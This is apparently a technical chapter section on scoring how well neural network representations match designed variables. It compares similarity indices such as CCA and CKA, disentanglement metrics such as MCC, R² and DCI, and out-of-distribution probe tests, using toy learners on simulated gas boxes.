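Similarity indices compare a learner's activations with the designed variables without a separate probe, so they avoid the question behind most arguments about probes, which is how much the probe itself could compute. The experimenter runs the learner on n simulated boxes and records the activations in a table R, with one row per box and one column per unit. A second table, Z, holds the designed variables for the same boxes. The index reduces the two tables to one number, usually between 0 (no similarity) and 1 (a perfect match). Researchers mainly use these indices to compare two neural networks, or a network with a brain, but the designed variables can take the place of the second network.

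### The formulas

All the formulas below assume that each column has had its mean subtracted.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of R's columns and a weighted sum of Z's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the smaller table runs out of columns. If the correlations are ρ₁ to ρ_k, a common summary is

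CCA = (ρ₁² + … + ρ_k²) / k.

If T is the only designed variable, there is one pair, and the score is the R² of a linear probe measured on its training data.

*Singular vector CCA* (SVCCA) keeps just enough of each table's largest principal components to account for a chosen share of the variance, such as 99%, and then applies CCA to those components. This reduces the influence of noise in low-variance directions.

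*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) became popular after Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. Its linear version is

CKA = ‖RᵀZ‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ ‖ZᵀZ‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit and every designed variable. One can get the same number by comparing boxes instead of units. Take the inner product of the activations for every two boxes, do the same with the designed variables, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Other versions replace the inner product with a similarity that fades with distance.

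*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) comes from neuroscience. In the version provided by *DNNBrain*, a toolbox for comparing networks with brains, the experimenter measures the distance between every pair of inputs in each system, then correlates the two sets of distances. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) cites a proof that RSA is equivalent to CKA if it includes an extra centring step.

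### What each index ignores

| Index | Changes to the representation that do not affect the score | Standard of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | Invertible affine map |
| SVCCA | Any invertible linear map, if the same directions survive the cut | Affine, for those directions only |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection and one scale factor for everything | Stricter than affine |
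| RSA with Euclidean distances | The same as linear CKA | Stricter than affine |

All four also ignore added constants. RSA with a rank correlation ignores any increasing function of the distances as well.

CKA ignores rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling, but not rescaling each variable by a different factor, so its standard is not on the ladder described earlier. The pair (3V, −2T) recovers temperature and volume up to permutation and rescaling. CCA gives it a score of 1 against (T, V), but CKA gives 0.93 because the two scale factors differ. For (100V, −2T), CKA drops to 0.71. MIX gets a CKA of 1 even though it mixes the variables, because its sums and differences only rotate, reflect and uniformly stretch the plane of T and V.

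Researchers disagree about whether a similarity index should ignore scale. Nielsen and colleagues argue that it should ignore exactly those transformations that leave the model's output probabilities unchanged. For the networks in their theorem, these are invertible linear maps, which the output weights can undo. This favours CCA, which ignores such maps. But Kornblith and colleagues argue that an invertible linear map can leave a network's output unchanged and still change how the network trains, since gradient descent learns fastest along directions of high variance. They also found that networks trained from different random starts had similar large principal components. An index that ignores scale would give these no more weight than the small ones.

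The scale of a direction may also depend on the random weights at the start of training. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it using only linear maps. They proved that two runs of idealised gradient descent from different random weights almost surely end with a CKA below 1, even though two runs on the same data differ by at most an invertible linear map. More training data does not fix this by itself, but with weight decay the discrepancy disappears as the data grow. Two learners may therefore have a CKA below 1 only because they started from different weights.

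### Scoring the four learners

CKA ignores overall scale, so we can take T and V to have variance 1. UNREAD then has variance 1 in its temperature coordinate and 9 in the nuisance coordinate, which has no covariance with T:

CKA(UNREAD, T) = 1² / √(1² + 9²) = 1/√82 ≈ 0.11.

Both coordinates of MIX have variance 2 and covariance 1 with T:

CKA(MIX, T) = (1² + 1²) / √(2² + 2²) ≈ 0.71.

The table gives the scores for a large number of boxes. RSA here correlates squared distances, and its score for UNREAD is calculated assuming that the nuisance coordinate's distribution has the same shape as T's.

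| Learner | CCA with T | CKA with T | CKA with (T, V) | RSA with T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CUBE | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| MIX | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| UNREAD | 1 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

A linear probe recovers T perfectly from both MIX and UNREAD, and CCA also gives both a perfect score. CKA gives lower scores because, as Kornblith and colleagues show, it amounts to CCA with each direction weighted by its variance. It therefore measures how much of the representation is about T, much as reverse R² does. Adding V to the designed variables raises MIX's CKA score to 1 but lowers CUBE's, because T³ has over 5,000 times the variance of V, while the designed variables have equal variance.

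UNREAD's low score illustrates a general result. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two representations that are identical except for strong, irrelevant noise in many directions of one. Their CKA is at most about √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions in the clean representation and P is the number of inputs. With one dimension and 10,000 inputs, the bound is about 0.01.

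The SVCCA score for UNREAD depends on how much variance is kept. The score is 1 at a threshold of 99%, which retains both coordinates, but 0 at 85%, which retains only the nuisance coordinate because it alone accounts for 90% of the variance.

RSA compares distances, and the distances in COPY depend little on differences in temperature. The squared distance between two boxes' velocities is about 10,000 times the *sum* of their temperatures, so two boxes at T = 8 are further apart than a box at T = 8 and one at T = 1. In CUBE, the distances are distorted but still related to T. Temperatures 1 and 3 are further apart than 7 and 8, but their cubes are closer together (a difference of 26, compared with 169). A rank correlation would not correct this, because the order of the distances has changed.

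### Scores that come free

If R is p columns of pure noise, its expected CCA score with T is p/(n − 1). With 101 boxes, fifty noise units score 0.5 on average and a hundred score exactly 1. The same problem arises when a probe is scored on the data used to fit it. Kornblith and colleagues proved that it affects any index that is unchanged by invertible linear maps. When a representation has at least as many independent dimensions as there are inputs, such a map can turn it into any other such representation, so the index must give all of them the same score.

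CKA has a milder version of the problem. Suppose the experimenter shuffles the rows of one table, so that each box's activations are paired with another box's temperature. Shi and colleagues give the average CKA over all shufflings:

chance CKA = √(PR(R) × PR(Z)) / (n − 1).

PR is the *participation ratio*, the squared total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances of the principal components. It measures the effective number of directions in which a table varies. A table that varies equally in five directions has a PR of 5. UNREAD has a PR of 1.2 because one direction accounts for most of its variance.

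Two networks of 1,000 units that output pure noise would have a CKA of about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs, and the score approaches 1 as the number of units grows. The inflation is smaller against a single designed variable, whose PR is 1. But with 100 boxes, COPY would still score about 0.09 against T, almost as much as UNREAD, which does contain T. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) argues for a debiased version of CKA. Shi and colleagues prove that the debiased score averages exactly zero over shufflings.

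Recording too few neurons has the opposite effect. Kang and colleagues show that a small sample of neurons misrepresents the directions in which the whole population varies, so both CCA and CKA come out too low. This matters for comparisons with brains, but anyone studying a simulated learner can record every unit.

Shuffling does not protect against a badly chosen set of inputs. Suppose the designer made most of the hot boxes large, so that T and V had a correlation of 0.9. A learner that stored only the volume would have a CKA of 0.81 with temperature. Shuffled data would give a score near zero, so the 0.81 would look highly significant, but it would come from the correlation in the inputs, not from the learner. In a simulation, the designer can avoid this by varying T and V independently. In photographs or sentences, many properties occur together, so two networks that respond to different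 properties may look alike for the same reason.

### When the score and the network disagree

CKA can fall a long way without any loss of information. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, split the inputs into two groups and moved one group's activations further and further in a fixed direction. They proved that the CKA between the original and the altered representation tends to

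ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / (average of ‖x‖²) × √PR,

where ρ is the smaller group's share of the inputs, m is that group's average activation and x is the original activation for one input. If the smaller group is a single input out of many thousands, the limit is usually close to zero.

CKA can also be close to zero when one table holds a designed variable and the other contains an exact copy of it. Suppose a learner represents each of 1,000 boxes with two coordinates. The first is T, and the second is zero for every box except one, which has T = 8 and a second coordinate of 1,000. The CKA between this representation and T is 0.008, although a linear probe still recovers T perfectly from the first coordinate.

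In one experiment, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two separate cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. CKA between the original and shifted data soon dropped below 0.2, although no point had moved relative to the others in its cube. In another experiment, they moved some of a trained image classifier's activations in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered activations fell to nearly zero, while a single linear classifier still classified both sets with over 90% accuracy.

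Davari and colleagues could also push CKA toward values they chose. They started with a network that classified 85.9% of its test images correctly, then trained it to keep its outputs but change the CKA between its layers. The resulting grids of CKA values resembled target pictures that included a carrot and a Christmas tree, and accuracy never fell below 85.3%. They do not conclude that CKA is useless, since many applications may never encounter such distortions. But some distortions do arise naturally, and they cite a finding that the high CKA between late layers of very large networks came from a few dominant inputs.

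Indices that use only the order of distances are less fragile. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) use the share of input triplets on which two representations agree about which of two inputs is nearer to the third. Unrelated representations of any width score about ½, provided ties are rare, and corrupting one box in 1,000 can change the score by at most 0.003. CUBE would still score below 1 because cubing the temperatures changes some of these orderings. For example, a box at T = 4 is nearer to one at T = 6 than to one at T = 1, but after cubing it is nearer to the one at T = 1.

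CKA can also stay high after important information is removed. Deleting T from UNREAD leaves a CKA of 0.99 with the original. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same weakness in BERT. They deleted principal components from its last layer, smallest first, and tested how well a linear probe could still judge the sentiment of film reviews. They counted the change as detected once an index measured a larger difference than it usually does between two BERTs trained from different random seeds.

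| Index | Share of components deleted before it noticed | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% by guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |

The Procrustes distance rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations. It detected the deletions earliest, but it was also the most sensitive to the random seed. When two BERTs differed only in their seeds, it scored their seventh layers as less similar to each other than the seventh layer was to any other layer of the same network.

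Ding and colleagues then ranked networks by how much they differed in accuracy and checked whether each index produced a similar ranking. On most tests of language models, the Procrustes distance performed best or nearly best. None of the three indices predicted well which networks would fail a stress test on numerical reasoning, with rank correlations of 0.12 or less. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, calls this kind of test grounding by prediction. The alternative is grounding by design, which means building groups of networks known to be similar within each group and different between groups.

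### The case for global geometry

Kornblith and colleagues supported CKA with a test of this second kind. They trained ten image networks with the same architecture from different random starts, then looked for the layer in one network most similar to each layer in another. CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time. CCA reached at most 10.6% and SVCCA at most 15.1%, depending on how the correlations were combined. On transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every index did reasonably well. CKA also helped diagnose a problem in an image network made eight times deeper than a standard one. More than half of its layers were nearly the same as the last, and linear classifiers trained on those layers confirmed that the extra depth was not improving the representation.

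UNREAD's CKA score of 0.11 is more informative about how it organises its inputs than its probe score of 1. Boxes that lie close together in UNREAD usually share a value of the nuisance coordinate rather than a temperature, so a search for similar boxes would mostly return boxes with the wrong temperature. Computing CKA also doesn't require choosing a probe family or penalty. In the experiments with DINOv3, the choice of penalty alone doubled one random network's probe score.

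The experimenter has to choose units for the designed variables, though. MIX has a CKA of 1 with (T, V), but measuring volume in units half as large doubles every value of V and lowers the score to 0.86, even though the learner hasn't changed. Rescaling each designed variable to variance 1 is a consistent convention, but it assumes that a good learner would weight them equally.

The geometry of a learner's representations also does not determine how well it would adapt to a new task. Sweeney (2026) proved in *The Geometry of Updates* that two tasks can have identical representations but require output-layer changes in completely unrelated directions. In an experiment with a language model, the tasks shared the same prompts and differed only in the words used as answers, so the activations were the same for every task. Comparing activations identified the best task to train on 20% of the time,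 no better than chance, while a method that also used the model's errors did so 66.7% of the time.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis after calibration

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks are trained on different kinds of data. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. It resembles Wentworth's claim that different learners find the same abstractions. But the evidence comes from comparing networks with each other, so even a strong result would not show which variables the networks share.

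Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, checked how much of the apparent convergence was due to chance. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Each pair's score was the highest CKA between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. The scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. However, more capable models tend to be wider, which raises the CKA expected by chance, and deeper, which increases the number of layer pairs over which the maximum is taken.

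To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shufflings, they took the score τ that only about 5% of them exceeded. The calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below τ. The correlation between calibrated CKA and ability was only 0.45. A different measure was almost unaffected and stayed near 0.85. This was the overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours in one model and its ten nearest in the other. Its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 1%, regardless of the models' width. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them, and they named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

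Shi and colleagues object that the correction may have removed a real trend. Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.5 and a chance level of 0.1 in shuffled data, while another pair has a CKA of 0.42 and a chance level of 0.4. The correction compares the highest observed score, 0.5 from the first pair, with the highest shuffled score, about 0.4 from the second. The calibrated score is therefore about 0.17, whereas the first pair alone would score 0.44. As models grow, their highest-dimensional layers can raise the highest shuffled score faster than the best match improves.

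For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibrating the maximum changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layers in advance, either halfway through the models or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its original sign. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question, so the fall from 0.86 to 0.45 is weak evidence against it.

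The neighbour result holds in both analyses, but it meets a looser standard than CKA. If temperature varied continuously, a learner that stored only T³ would have nearly the same nearest neighbours as one that stored T, because cubing stretches any small range of temperatures almost evenly. The result also depends on the number of inputs. A later study that Shi and colleagues discuss used up to a million image–caption pairs, and the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell sharply. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to scale, since the ten nearest of a million inputs are much closer than the ten nearest of a thousand. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of inputs, the overlap stayed nearly constant.

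## Scores that match learned coordinates to designed variables

MIX stores the sum and the difference of temperature and volume, and CKA gives it a perfect score against that pair of variables. But changing either coordinate of MIX alone changes both the temperature and the volume. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must slide a cup without moving the knife beside it. If one coordinate mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can also shift the knife. Several scores therefore test whether each designed variable has its own coordinate.

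### How the scores work

The most popular is the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC). Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on recovering hidden variables and found that 25 used MCC, 9 used R² and 2 used a method called DCI. To compute MCC, the experimenter correlates every designed variable with every coordinate and ignores the signs. They then pair variables with coordinates, one to one, so that the total is as high as possible, and average the paired correlations:

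MCC = (1/k) × max over π of Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, r_π(i))|

Here k is the number of designed variables, and π(i) is the coordinate paired with variable i.

In MIX, each coordinate has an absolute correlation of 1/√2 with each variable, so the MCC is 0.71, the lowest possible score for a rotation of two uncorrelated variables with equal variance. In CUBE, T has a correlation of 0.93 with T³, and V has a correlation of 1 with its own coordinate, so the MCC is 0.97. Using rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values, raises CUBE's score to 1.

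MCC with ordinary correlation reaches 1 only if, for each variable, some coordinate is a rescaled and possibly shifted copy of it. With rank correlation, the coordinate can be any rising or falling function of the variable. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) treats MCC as a proxy for a looser standard, recovery up to a separate invertible function of each variable, and reports almost identical results with both kinds of correlation. But both versions can give a low score to a learner that meets this standard. Suppose a learner stores V exactly and stores the temperatures 1 to 8 as 5, 1, 8, 3, 6, 2, 7 and 4. It has kept all the information and hasn't mixed the variables, but the stored temperatures have a correlation of only 0.10 with T by either measure, so the MCC is 0.55.

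R² for several variables is calculated by fitting each designed variable as a weighted sum of all the coordinates and averaging the results. It reaches 1 if an affine map turns the representation into the designed variables, so MIX passes. In their work on misspecified structure, Li and colleagues use MCC to test whether the learner recovered individual variables, and R² to test whether it recovered the space that those variables span.

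DCI, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018, stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The experimenter trains a probe to predict every designed variable from all the coordinates and records how much each coordinate contributes to each prediction. If P_ij is the share of coordinate i's contributions that goes to variable j, the coordinate's disentanglement is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ P_ij log_k P_ij.

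A coordinate's disentanglement score is 1 if the coordinate helps to predict only one variable and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall score D is an average that gives more weight to coordinates that contribute more to the predictions. Completeness applies the same formula to each variable, and is 1 if only one coordinate helps to predict that variable. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

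Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) showed in *DCI-ES* that if all three scores equal 1 and there are as many coordinates as variables, the learner has recovered each variable up to a separate invertible function. With a linear probe, only the order, scale and sign remain unknown. The nonlinear result requires a measure of contribution that is zero only when the probe ignores the coordinate. Some common measures violate this, because a coordinate that helps on some inputs and hurts on others can have an average contribution of zero.

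Another score, *explicitness*, is 1 if the simplest probe already does as well as the most powerful one. MIX gets 1 for informativeness and explicitness but 0 for disentanglement. CUBE gets 1 for disentanglement, completeness and (with a flexible probe) informativeness, but less than 1 for explicitness if the simplest probe is linear. Together, the scores distinguish mixing from bending, which a single score would not do.

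The table compares each learner with the pair (T, V), using a large number of boxes and linear probes:

| Learner | MCC | MCC with ranks | R² | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| CUBE | 0.97 | 1 | 0.93 | 1 |
| MIX | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| UNREAD | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 or 0.31 |

UNREAD has two values for D because researchers handle missing variables in different ways, as explained below.

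The scores also differ in how much they penalize partial mixing. Suppose a learner's two coordinates are T + V/2 and V + T/2. Its R² is 1 and its MCC is 0.89, which could be read as near success, but its D is only 0.08, which could be read as near failure. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) proposes a score that counts errors instead of grading the amount of mixing. The experimenter writes down which variables each coordinate should measure, runs a statistical test on each pair of coordinate and variable, and counts the pairs where the result differs from what was expected. If each coordinate should measure one variable, then given enough data, this learner and MIX would both have two errors and CUBE would have none. None of the 62 papers in the review used this score.

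### Representations built by hand

When a trained network gets a low score, the fault may lie with the network or with the metric. Joshi and colleagues removed this ambiguity by writing down representations as formulas instead of training networks. Since they knew exactly how each representation related to the designed variables, any wrong score was the metric's error. They tested for four properties:

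| Desired property | MCC | R² | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations among the designed variables do not affect the score | No | Yes | Partly |
| The score falls if the learner drops an informative variable, but not a redundant one | No | Partly | Partly |
| Extra coordinates do not affect the score | No | No | No |
| Noise scores about 0 | No | Yes | Partly |

The trouble with correlated variables is easy to see in the learner that stores T + V/2 and V + T/2. If T and V have equal variance and correlation ρ, its MCC is

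(1 + ρ/2) / √(1.25 + ρ).

The MCC is 0.89 when T and V are independent and 0.99 when their correlation ρ is 0.9, although the learner stores the same two mixtures in both cases. When T and V are nearly the same, almost any mixture of them correlates strongly with both. In the experiments, the MCC of mixed representations approached that of perfectly separated ones as the correlation between variables grew, and this bias was worse with more variables.

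MIX is an exception. Its score falls from 0.71 to 0.60 at ρ = 0.9 because the difference T − V then has an absolute correlation of only 0.22 with either variable. Correlation between the variables can therefore raise or lower MCC. D still distinguished mixed representations from separated ones, but it was close to 0 even for moderate mixing.

Correlation between the variables did not affect R² for representations that kept every variable, but it can raise R² for a variable that a representation leaves out. If T and V have a correlation of 0.9, a learner that stores only T gets an R² of 1 for T and 0.81 for V.

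### Missing and redundant variables

Suppose a learner keeps only one of ten independent variables. R² correctly falls to about 0.1. MCC stays at 1 in Joshi and colleagues' experiments, because their version averages only over matched pairs. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) instead divides by the number of designed variables, as in the formula above, which gives 0.1 if a missing coordinate counts as a correlation of 0. A reader who sees an MCC of 1 therefore needs to know what the experimenter divided by.

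D fell steadily in the experiments as more variables were missing, but Joshi and colleagues also prove that it should stay at 1. A difference in scaling probably explains the conflict. In their proof, a variable that the probe cannot predict has contributions near zero, so it hardly affects D. Eastwood and colleagues scale the contributions to each variable to add up to 1, so a missing variable counts as much as any other. UNREAD, which has lost V, gets a D of 1 without this scaling. With it, D is 0.31 if the meaningless contributions to V split evenly between the two coordinates.

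Dropping a variable does not always lose information. In the electric circuit that Joshi and colleagues describe, two laws link the four quantities:

resistance = R₀ × (1 + α × temperature)

voltage = current × resistance

R₀ and α are constants, so temperature and current together determine the resistance and the voltage. The *effective dimensionality*, the number of quantities that can vary independently, is therefore two. A learner that kept only temperature and current would lose no information.

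MCC cannot show this. If it averages over matched pairs, the learner scores 1, but so would a learner that kept only the temperature. If it divides by four, the learner scores 0.5 and appears to have lost half the information. Scores that use a probe are more likely to show it, since the probe can predict the missing quantities from the ones that remain. In the experiments, R² (here based on a flexible regression) and D both stayed near 1 when the missing variable was the cube of another one. But when the missing variable depended jointly on two others, both scores fell as if information had been lost.

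That failure may not occur in the circuit. If the current and the resistance vary independently by about 10% around their averages, a linear map from temperature and current predicts the voltage with an R² of 0.995. A product of independent quantities that average zero is harder to predict with a linear map, because it has no correlation with either of them.

Redundancy can also lower the score of a perfect learner. If a representation holds both temperature and resistance in separate coordinates, a flexible probe can use either one to predict the other, so D falls below 1. More data did not remove this error. A designer who lists the temperature, volume and pressure of an ideal gas would have the same problems, since any two determine the third when the number of particles is fixed.

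### Wide representations and noise

Most networks have far more units than there are designed variables. Exact copies of a variable did not lower any of the scores, but other extra coordinates did. For example, a learner might store an angle as its sine and cosine. Together they determine the angle, but neither has a correlation of 1 with it, and MCC can use only one of them. Joshi and colleagues found an MCC of about 0.85 with two such coordinates per variable. When they divided each variable's range among ten coordinates, MCC fell to about 0.65 although no information was missing, while D stayed near 1.

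D had the opposite problem with linear mixtures. It rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per variable to about 0.80 with ten, even though the coordinates were still mixtures. This may be because a few of the many random mixtures happen to consist mostly of one variable, and the probe relies on those.

Noise can also earn a high MCC. Over n samples, the correlation between a variable and a coordinate of pure noise is typically about 1/√n in size. The matching does not pick a typical coordinate, however, but one of the best of m. The largest of m such correlations is about

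√(2 ln m / n),

and when there are many more coordinates than variables, each variable can have a partner close to this value. COPY has 10,000 coordinates, so with 100 boxes the formula gives 0.43, although no velocity has any true correlation with temperature.

The measured scores were even higher than the formula's values. Pure noise had an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many coordinates as samples and as many coordinates as variables. The formula gives 0.48 for ten coordinates and 20 samples. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to approximations that break down when there are few coordinates and samples.

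They advise distrusting MCC whenever m/n is above 0.1, but the formula does not really support a rule based on the ratio alone, because with 1,000 coordinates and 2,000 samples the ratio is again one half, yet the formula gives only 0.08. Their other advice, to score a noise representation with the same m and n, is safer. Choosing the pairs on half of the samples and computing the correlations on the other half would also remove most of the inflation. R² was not inflated because they computed it on held-out data, and it stayed near 0 for noise at every size they tried.

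Even without noise, how to interpret an MCC depends on the number of variables. A random rotation of d independent variables scores roughly √(2 ln d / d), which Zheng and colleagues use as a reference line. With 1,000 variables this is 0.12, so an MCC of 0.7 would show that the learner had largely separated the variables. With two variables, MIX gets the same 0.7.

### Present, separate and usable

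Zheng and colleagues use R² to test whether the designed variables are present in the representation, and MCC to test whether each has its own coordinate. They use practical tasks to test whether a new module can act through those coordinates.

The learner is a network that predicts the representation of the next observation without reconstructing the observation. Under idealised conditions, including independent, normally distributed variables, this training recovers the variables up to a rotation. As in linear ICA with normal variables, the distribution alone is not enough to identify the right rotation. *DSReg* therefore determines which parts of the observation depend on each coordinate and chooses the rotation with the sparsest dependence. In theory, this works if no two variables affect exactly the same parts.

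In one test, eight variables each set the brightness of a different coloured part of an image. The rotation raised MCC from 0.625 to 0.958 but left R² at 0.918, so reporting only R² would have hidden the difference between the two representations.

The difference was just as clear when the experimenters had only a few labelled examples. For each variable, they used these examples to choose the single coordinate most strongly correlated with it and to fit a scale and an offset. The average R² of the predictions was −0.08 before the rotation, slightly worse than always guessing the mean, and 0.88 after it. On MIX, this method could not reach an R² above 0.5 for T with any number of labels.

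The rotation produced smaller gains on the practical tasks. The experimenters fitted simple models of how the representation changes over time, in which each coordinate could depend on only one or two inputs. With networks trained on images, the rotation reduced the error in a control task from 0.63 to 0.52 and raised the R² of predictions five steps ahead from 0.74 to 0.81. The mixed representation was therefore far more usable than its MCC suggested, even for modules designed to benefit from separate coordinates, and a module that can read all the coordinates at once does not need the rotation.

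The metrics can also rank learners differently. On rendered 3D shapes, the unrotated network had an MCC of 0.64 and a D of 0.30. A β-VAE, a network trained to reconstruct images from a few roughly independent coordinates, had an MCC of only 0.27 but a D of 0.32. The difference in D is well within the variation between runs, so D does not support the large gap in MCC. The β-VAE's R² was 0.19 with a linear map but 0.74 with a flexible probe, which means much of the information was present in nonlinear form. *DSReg* scored above 0.9 on both MCC and D.

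*CausalVerse* applies MCC and R² to more realistic simulations, including a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring and light bending as it passes between materials. Chen and colleagues trained several published methods on images of these three scenes without giving them the true variables. They also trained a network with the true variables as labels, to check that high scores were possible:

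| Method | Average MCC | Average R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Contrastive Learning has the highest R² of the unlabelled methods, so it has kept nearly all the information, but its MCC shows that it has not learned a separate, rescaled copy of each variable. This is not a failure by its own standard, because Contrastive Learning and Multiview are designed only to recover a group of variables together, while Sufficient Change is designed to separate them. Mechanism Sparsity's low R² suggests that much of the information is missing or hard to extract, so its low MCC is weak evidence about whether it mixes the variables.

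The data also violated some of the methods' assumptions. Sufficient Change requires more than twice as many distinct settings as variables that change between them, and the scenes had only four settings. When Chen and colleagues generated 40,040 new images of the spring scene with enough settings, the method's MCC clearly improved. In another experiment, on images of people indoors, they gave the method wrong labels for the settings, and its R² fell to −6.77. That one result pulled its average R² over three conditions down to −2.07, so an average R² can be a poor measure of the typical case.

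## Whether a decoder still works outside its training conditions

Experimenters usually compute a probe's R² on held-out boxes from the same source as the boxes used to fit it. If hot boxes in that source are mostly large, a temperature probe can score well by tracking volume. A stricter test is to fit the probe under some conditions and score it under others without refitting it, keeping the learner unchanged throughout.

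Suppose T = V in every box used to fit a temperature probe. If the learner stores only the volume, the probe can still get an R² of 1, even on held-out boxes where T = V. When T and V vary independently, the frozen probe continues to output the volume. Its mean squared error is then 10.5, twice the variance of T, so its R² is −1.

The probe can fail in the same way on a learner that does hold the temperature. CUBE stores T³ and V. When the probe is fitted in boxes where T = V, least squares puts all the weight on V, because a weighted sum can match T exactly by using V but not by using T³. R² in the new boxes is again −1. This shows that the probe relied on a correlate of T, but T can still be recovered from CUBE by taking the cube root of T³.

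### New values, new combinations, new microstates

The new conditions may include temperatures outside the range used to fit the probe. An experimenter might fit the probe on temperature levels 1 to 4 and test it on levels 5 to 8 to see whether the representation keeps changing with temperature in the same way.

The test can also combine temperatures and volumes that each appeared in training, but never together. For example, the experimenter could leave all boxes that are both hot and large out of training, then test the probe on them. This catches probes that depend on which values occur together.

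The macrovariables can also stay the same while the microstates change. Suppose every particle moves left or right at a speed of exactly √T, instead of drawing its velocity from a bell curve. The variance is still T, so a learner that averages squared velocities gives the same output as before. Another learner might average the absolute speeds, square the result and multiply by π/2. That gives T for the bell curve but 1.57 T for the new gas, so a probe fitted on the old gas reads 57% too high.

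### A straight line through a curve

The best linear probe for CUBE fitted on levels 1 to 4 is T ≈ 1.41 + 0.0435 T³, with an R² of 0.91. At level 8, where T³ is 512, it predicts a temperature of 23.7 instead of 8. Its R² over levels 5 to 8 is −71. A probe fitted the same way on MIX is exact at every level. The probe for UNREAD also transfers exactly, although no later layer uses the temperature, and the probe for COPY transfers almost perfectly if it averages squared velocities.

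CUBE loses no information about T, since T can be recovered from T³ by taking a cube root. But the test requires a straight-line fit to hold outside the training levels, so only affine recovery passes. A more flexible probe does worse here. Adding the square of T³ as an input raises the probe's R² on levels 1 to 4 to 0.98, but at level 8 it predicts about −160. A probe that could take cube roots would transfer exactly, but the experimenter would have to know to include them.

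This demand comes from the change in temperature (T). If the experimenter fits the probe on small boxes and tests it on large ones, with all eight temperatures in both sets, CUBE scores 0.87 on each size.

Scoring predictions by their order instead of their size can hide large errors. CUBE's predictions still rise with temperature on levels 5 to 8, so their rank correlation with T is 1, and even the ordinary correlation is 0.99. But at level 8 the predicted temperature is nearly three times the true one, so the probe is too inaccurate to measure temperature.

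Another reply is to recalibrate the probe by using some labelled boxes from the new conditions to fit a new scale and offset for its output. CUBE then gets an R² of 0.98. This is a weak test for CUBE because only one of its coordinates depends on T, so fitting a new scale and offset amounts to fitting a new probe. It is a real test in a network with hundreds of units, because hundreds of weights stay fixed. Recalibrating means giving up the claim that the probe works where nobody knows the true values, which is where Wentworth wanted to use his instrument.

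The experimenter can also refit the whole probe with a few labels from the new conditions and count how many it needs, whereas MIX needs none. With refitting, the test measures how easily someone could learn to read the variable, much as description length does.

### The same scenes in another style

Because SVG-World can draw the same positions in two styles, it is well suited to testing new microstates. Kutluozen and colleagues fitted linear probes to DINOv3's averaged patch activations in one style and applied them in the other, after subtracting each style's average activations. The table gives the mean correlation between predicted and true positions:

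| Network | Within a style | Across styles |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Random weights | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Both networks lost accuracy, but the gap between them stayed at about 0.4. The gap was widest for the positions of the two animals. The pretrained network's probes still predicted these with a correlation of about 0.76, while the correlation for the random network's probes fell to around zero.

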